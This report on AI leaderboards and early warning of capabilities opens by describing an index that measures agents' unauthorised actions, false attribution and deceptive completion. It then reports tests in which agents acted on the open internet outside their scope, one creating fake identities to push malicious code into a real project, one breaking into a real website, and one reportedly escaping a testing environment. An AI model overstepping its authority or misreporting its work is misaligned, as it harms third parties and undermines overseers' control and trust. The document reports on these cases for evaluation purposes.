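Arena began measuring unauthorised behaviour in October 2026 with its Alignment Index, which it builds from real agent sessions by looking for three signals: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. At the salon, an unauthorised action might be cancelling an appointment the owner wanted to keep. False attribution might be telling a customer that the owner had approved a discount when she hadn't. Deceptive completion would be reporting that the booking page works on phones without finishing that part.

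The main Agent Arena ranking can miss all three, because users may approve a task without noticing what went wrong. A model could therefore place near the top of this ranking and much lower on the other, which would matter more to anyone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised.

It is hard to decide what the user authorised. An owner who says "sort out the calendar" may or may not expect the agent to cancel anything. Arena's two brief announcements of the index don't explain how it settles such cases or how often it gets them wrong. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a careful approach in which an AI judge reads each session and records whether a fault occurred, whether the decision was a close call, and whether the fault was severe. A fault is severe if it was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences, such as damage that is hard to undo. Buyers would learn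 much more from scores that separated these cases than from a single rank.

Comparing agents by the share of their sessions that contain a violation can also penalise those that do more. If two agents each overstep on one action in 1,000, but one takes 20 actions per session and the other takes 200, about 2% of the first agent's sessions and 18% of the second's will contain a violation. Agents differ widely in how long they work, as Fable 5.2 and Carbon did on Arena's coding tasks. A fair index would have to allow for this, although deleting a customer's data does the same harm however many careful steps came before.

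#### What UK AISI found in its own tests

UK AISI found much more serious behaviour in the summer of 2026, after running a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with agents using seven leading models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the open internet outside the test's scope, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The volunteer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

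UK AISI ran these tests under unusual conditions. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and some of the instructions contained mistakes. It also had no system designed to watch the tests as they ran. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to its account quoted in Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*. Because of these conditions, the ten runs can't show how often the public versions of these models would do something similar. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives the same warning about alarming test results in general, because many of them come from stress tests rather than ordinary use.

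Experts disagreed about how much to blame the models. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued that people had built agents to hack and put them in a permissive environment, so their hacking was unsurprising. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several companies kept choosing routes nobody had authorised. The evidence partly supports both views. The set-up made the behaviour possible, but in some runs the agent went beyond its instructions even though it could have completed the task as intended.

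The other five models did nothing like this, but that is weak evidence that they are safer. If UK AISI divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17. A model that oversteps in 16% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of staying within its authority in all 17. A less capable model may also stay within its authority because it is unable to overstep. Running several convincing fake identities takes skill, so greater capability can make this kind of failure more likely, even if it makes careless mistakes rarer.

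It is also sometimes unclear whether an agent has exceeded its authority. In a separate test by the security firm Irregular, GPT-5.6 Sol broke into a real website after a configuration error gave it internet access. Mint reports that OpenAI said the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. The model had been told to exploit weaknesses and that it had no internet access. Kimi K3 may have done something similar. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports a claim by Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity firm, that the model broke out of a cyber-testing environment.

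In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), attributed the decision to tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI has a strong commercial interest in releasing its best models, so holding one back is better evidence of a problem than another company's criticism would be. However, the tests were internal, so outsiders can't compare GPT-6.1 Astra's failures with those of models that other companies did release.

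## What leaderboards have signalled in advance

A leaderboard can warn of a new capability only if its result appears before other evidence makes the capability obvious, and the time between the two is the lead time. A good early signal also has few misses (real advances the leaderboard didn't show) and few false alarms (high scores without a real advance). Suppose ten models in a year bring a real advance, and a leaderboard flags eight of them along with four ordinary models. It missed two of the ten advances, and four of its twelve alarms were false. A reader who reacts only to very large score leads will get fewer false alarms but more misses.

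Famous cases can show how far ahead the signal came and how much anyone could have learned from it. They can't supply these rates, because people remember the advances that leaderboards signalled and rarely list the ones that no leaderboard did.

### DeepSeek in January 2025

The usual example of a correct early signal is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that became famous worldwide in the last week of January 2025. The dates below come from Epoch AI, Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) and China Daily's *China's DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT in US app downloads* (2025).

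| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V3 model |
| 10 January 2025 | It releases its app, which runs on V3 |
| 20 January | It releases R1, a reasoning model |
| 24 January | R1 ranks third on Chatbot Arena |
| 27 January | The app overtakes ChatGPT on Apple's US App Store |

Arena's lead over the App Store was three days, and even that overstates how early the signal was, because the app was already popular. Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimated more than a million downloads by 24 January, the day of the Arena rank. DeepSeek had also presented R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at release, so Arena's contribution was evidence from a source other than DeepSeek.

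Scores that Epoch later calculated for its Capabilities Index confirm that evidence. R1 scores 139.7, and o1, the leading model at the time, scores 142.7. V3 had already come within about two points of the best model without extended reasoning. Had that comparison been available in December, it would have given readers a month's warning.

Arena may also have given a slower signal. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, which charts data from Stanford University's AI Index, shows the best American model leading the best Chinese one by 103 points in January 2024 and by 23 in February 2025. The American model's expected win rate therefore fell from 64% to 53%. These two data points don't show when the gap narrowed. Arena gave many months' notice if most of the change came during 2024, but almost none if R1 caused it, as Voronoi largely believes.

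### Anonymous models before launch

Appearances of unreleased models on Arena have signalled launches further in advance. By 29 April 2024, users had noticed a strong anonymous model called "gpt2-chatbot", and models with similar names followed in early May. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May, two weeks after users noticed the first model, and confirmed that one of these models had been a version of it.

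This correctly signalled a launch, but it was weaker evidence of a new capability. GPT-4o scores 128.8 on Epoch's index and the GPT-4 Turbo from a month earlier scores 127.6, a difference well within the margins of error. Users also had to guess who had made the model, and they had no public score, so they could judge it only from their own battles.

Meta's tests began up to three months before Llama 4 came out. The study of private testing discussed earlier attributed 27 anonymous models to Meta between January and March 2025, and Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 and 6 April. At least 25 of the 27 were therefore not part of that release, and the researchers published their count only afterwards. Anyone who spotted the models in February could have predicted a launch but not how good the product would be. Llama 4 Maverick then became the clearest case of a misleading signal, because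 a customised version had earned its second place on Arena. Epoch gives Maverick 133.0, more than 11 points behind a Gemini model that Google had released six days earlier.

### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

A leaderboard would give much more useful warnings if progress on one kind of task predicted progress on others. Models that score well on one benchmark do tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that both benchmarks ranked the models identically. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, such as mathematics and coding.

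Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch AI itself warns. Almost any test will rank a 2026 model above a 2023 model, so benchmarks with results from several years will correlate even if they disagree about today's leaders.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted mix of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. This mix accounts for about half the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it resembles a general capability. The essay offers two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs success on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

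The deep and contingent explanations predict nearly the same benchmark tables, but the right response to a warning depends on which is correct. A jump in mathematics is a reason to expect a jump in hacking if the deep explanation is correct, but under the contingent one this holds only if the developer has also worked on hacking.

The second pattern in the data, high scores on agent tasks combined with low scores on vision and advanced mathematics, slightly favours the contingent explanation. The five models that fit it best were all Claude models, so the essay calls it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The pattern was only borderline significant, so it is weak evidence. The essay suggests that a better test would be to check whether scores on an unusual task that developers haven't trained for still follow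 the general pattern.

### How Epoch combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models and benchmarks on one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

This is the curve that Arena uses for battles, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then fixes the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

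The method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 50% on a hard one, B is stronger, and results from models tested on both benchmarks show by how much. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 264 models and 59 benchmarks, none of which is an Arena board. Where a model has several settings, Epoch uses the best score on each benchmark, so the index estimates a model's best performance and ignores cost. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records a change in the statistical method in November 2026, so older and newer figures may differ a little.

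A single overall score hides what a model is especially good or bad at. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind the index and checks where it fails. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A buyer choosing a coding model by the index alone would have undervalued Claude Sonnet 4.5.

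Index points are also not equal steps of ability. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares them to IQ points, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the statistical model. The order of the models is therefore easier to trust than a claim that the pace of progress has doubled.

### Detecting a change of pace

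Ho and colleagues tested whether their method could detect a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. In artificial benchmark results that included such a doubling, it detected the change within two to three months under realistic conditions. It also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of cases where the pace had not changed, and in up to 54% under some conditions.

Suppose the pace doubles in 10 of every 100 periods checked, and the method detects all 10. It would also raise false alarms in about 34 of the other 90 periods (38%), so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to look for other evidence, which seems right. A laboratory could sensibly respond by running more tests, but an alarm this unreliable would be a poor reason for an expensive pause.

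On the real data, the method found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just short of the 2-fold threshold for an alarm. This estimate came more than a year later and used many more results than anybody had at the time. A forecast from September 2024, based only on earlier models, slightly underestimated the next year's progress. Reasoning models arrived that month, which the earlier scores could not have predicted.

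### Predicting one capability from others

General scores are better at estimating a capability that nobody has measured yet. Ho and colleagues used theirs to predict the task lengths that METR calls time horizons. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models, and in the rest, the general score explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

Single benchmarks usually did worse. The median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, and GPQA Diamond, the science test, reached 0.75. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but from only about ten models, where a high figure can easily be luck. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, did poorly, with a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than guessing the average.

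These predictions are more useful for saving time than for forecasting future models. METR needs long tasks and careful checking, while a laboratory can run many benchmarks in days, so a general score could give an estimate of a model's time horizon before METR finishes. Predicting the time horizon of a model that doesn't exist yet requires extending the trend, and the uncertainty grows quickly. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a range from 2.6 to 30 weeks that assumes the trend holds.

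Later checks of this kind will also be less independent, because Epoch has since added METR's time horizons to the index.

### Did coding scores warn of cyber capability?

Early warning would matter most for cyber capability, and there is good reason to expect coding scores to provide it. To turn a software flaw into an attack, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, run programs and work out why something failed, as it does when it fixes a bug.

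The figures below cover three models from the summer of 2026 and use ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3's score comes from the assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, and the other two come from OpenAI. These figures fall far short of a proper test, which would follow UK AISI's results on one fixed set of cyber tasks through 2025 and 2026 and compare each result with a coding score that had been public for some months.

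| Model | Released | Working code, LSCBench | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 89.1% | 37% | 78.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 91.3% | – | 32.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 56% | 100% |

Coding and cyber scores both rose from Sol to Astra, but two models are too few to show whether the scores are linked or simply both improve with newer models. There was also no lead time, because Artificial Analysis published both Terminal-Bench scores in September, the same month that Astra came out and OpenAI declared that the model had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold in its internal safety rules.

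Kimi K3 and Sol came out a week apart and wrote working code about equally often, yet Sol's ExploitBench score was more than twice as high. Different testers ran the two models, which could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it, because the institutes measured 76.2% for the leading American models, close to OpenAI's figure for Sol. Epoch's index, which includes ExploitBench, would not have revealed the gap either. It gives Sol 161.1 points and Kimi 157.3, with overlapping margins of error.

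One explanation is that OpenAI's models had more training in security-specific skills, which would fit the contingent world. Another is that LSCBench's functional tests were too easy to reveal a difference between the two models, and that Sol would have scored well ahead on a harder coding benchmark. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right, but they do show that models with similar coding scores can differ in cyber capability, which is a reason to test hacking ability directly.

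Results from 2025 are another reason for caution. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 6 points in the six months before OpenAI's audit, partly because of faulty tests. A reader who relied on that benchmark for early warning would have concluded that progress was slowing, while Epoch's index kept rising.

### Astra leads one board and is missing from another

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's index, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. In mid-November, ITHome's tables showed no OpenAI model in the top ten on Arena's Text board for two consecutive weeks. Someone who followed only one of these rankings might have thought OpenAI was ahead or behind, depending on which one.

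Google and Anthropic had released new models in the intervening two months, which explains some of the difference but not all of it. The November top ten still included Claude Opus 4.6 from February, Claude Opus 4.7 from April and Claude Fable 5 from June, all of which were older than Astra and scored lower on Epoch's index. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, about 6 points below even GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Astra replaced.

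Epoch's index estimates how hard a test a model can pass in its best setting, and many of its benchmarks cover difficult mathematics, science and programming. The Text board estimates which model's answers visitors prefer when they submit their own, mostly ordinary, requests. A model can therefore be far better at research mathematics without giving a better answer about removing red wine from a carpet. It can also miss the top ten on the Text board while trailing the leader only slightly. In ITHome's later table, the tenth-placed model had 1,501 points, enough to win about 46% of battles against the leader.

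Arena's WebDev and agent boards, which rank models on building things, came closer to Epoch's result. In the week of 16–22 November, GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of GPT-6 Astra, was fifth on the WebDev board and seventh on the agent board, close to the older model. Anthropic's new models were clearly ahead on both.

Even indexes built from automatic tests did not fully agree in September. Artificial Analysis scored Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on both its general index and its coding-agent index, but Astra's cost per task was about 40% of Fable's on the first and 60% on the second. For a company choosing between the two models that month, the lower cost mattered more than which model held a record. For somebody watching for dangerous capabilities, Epoch's index was more relevant, because the danger depends on what a model can do at its best. The Text board would not have helped either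 reader much.

### What happens near the ceiling

A benchmark separates models well only in the middle of its range. On Epoch's curve for ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, a model at 145 points on the index should score about 48% and a model at 150 about 72%. Models at 160 and 165 are just as far apart on the index, but their predicted scores are 95.5% and 98.4%, a gap of about one problem on a test with 43 problems. A benchmark is saturated at this point, meaning that it can no longer show whether models are still improving.

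Benchmark scores can also fail to show large differences between models at the bottom of the scale. Two models may both score 0% even if one is much closer to its first success.

How long a test stays useful depends on how steeply scores rise as models improve and on how fast models are improving. Models need to gain about 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, they would cross that range in about 11 months on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks generally saturate within one to three years.

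Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest part, were among the fastest to rise. When it opened in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, Astra solved 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%.

The first score is from the original 50 problems, and the second is from a corrected set of 43 that Epoch introduced in June 2026. Epoch puts the error rate of the original Tier 4 at 40% and rescales old scores to allow for it, which turns 5% into about 8% (5/0.6). The correction therefore explains very little of the rise, unless the new set is also much easier.

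Tier 4 was initially a poor early signal. A score of 5% on 50 problems means two or three correct answers, which is too few to show a trend. Ho and colleagues add that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because almost every model still scores near zero. A forecast made at that stage would tend to predict that models will succeed later than they actually do, which is dangerous if the benchmark measures something like hacking.

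A test is no longer useful for early warning once models reach its maximum score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a successor couldn't score higher, however much better it was at attacking software. OpenAI also tested Astra on ExploitGym, a harder test of the same skill, where it scored 42.4%. A further advance would show up there. Tests with scores in that range are the ones to watch for early warning, and their replacements need to be found before scores approach 100%.
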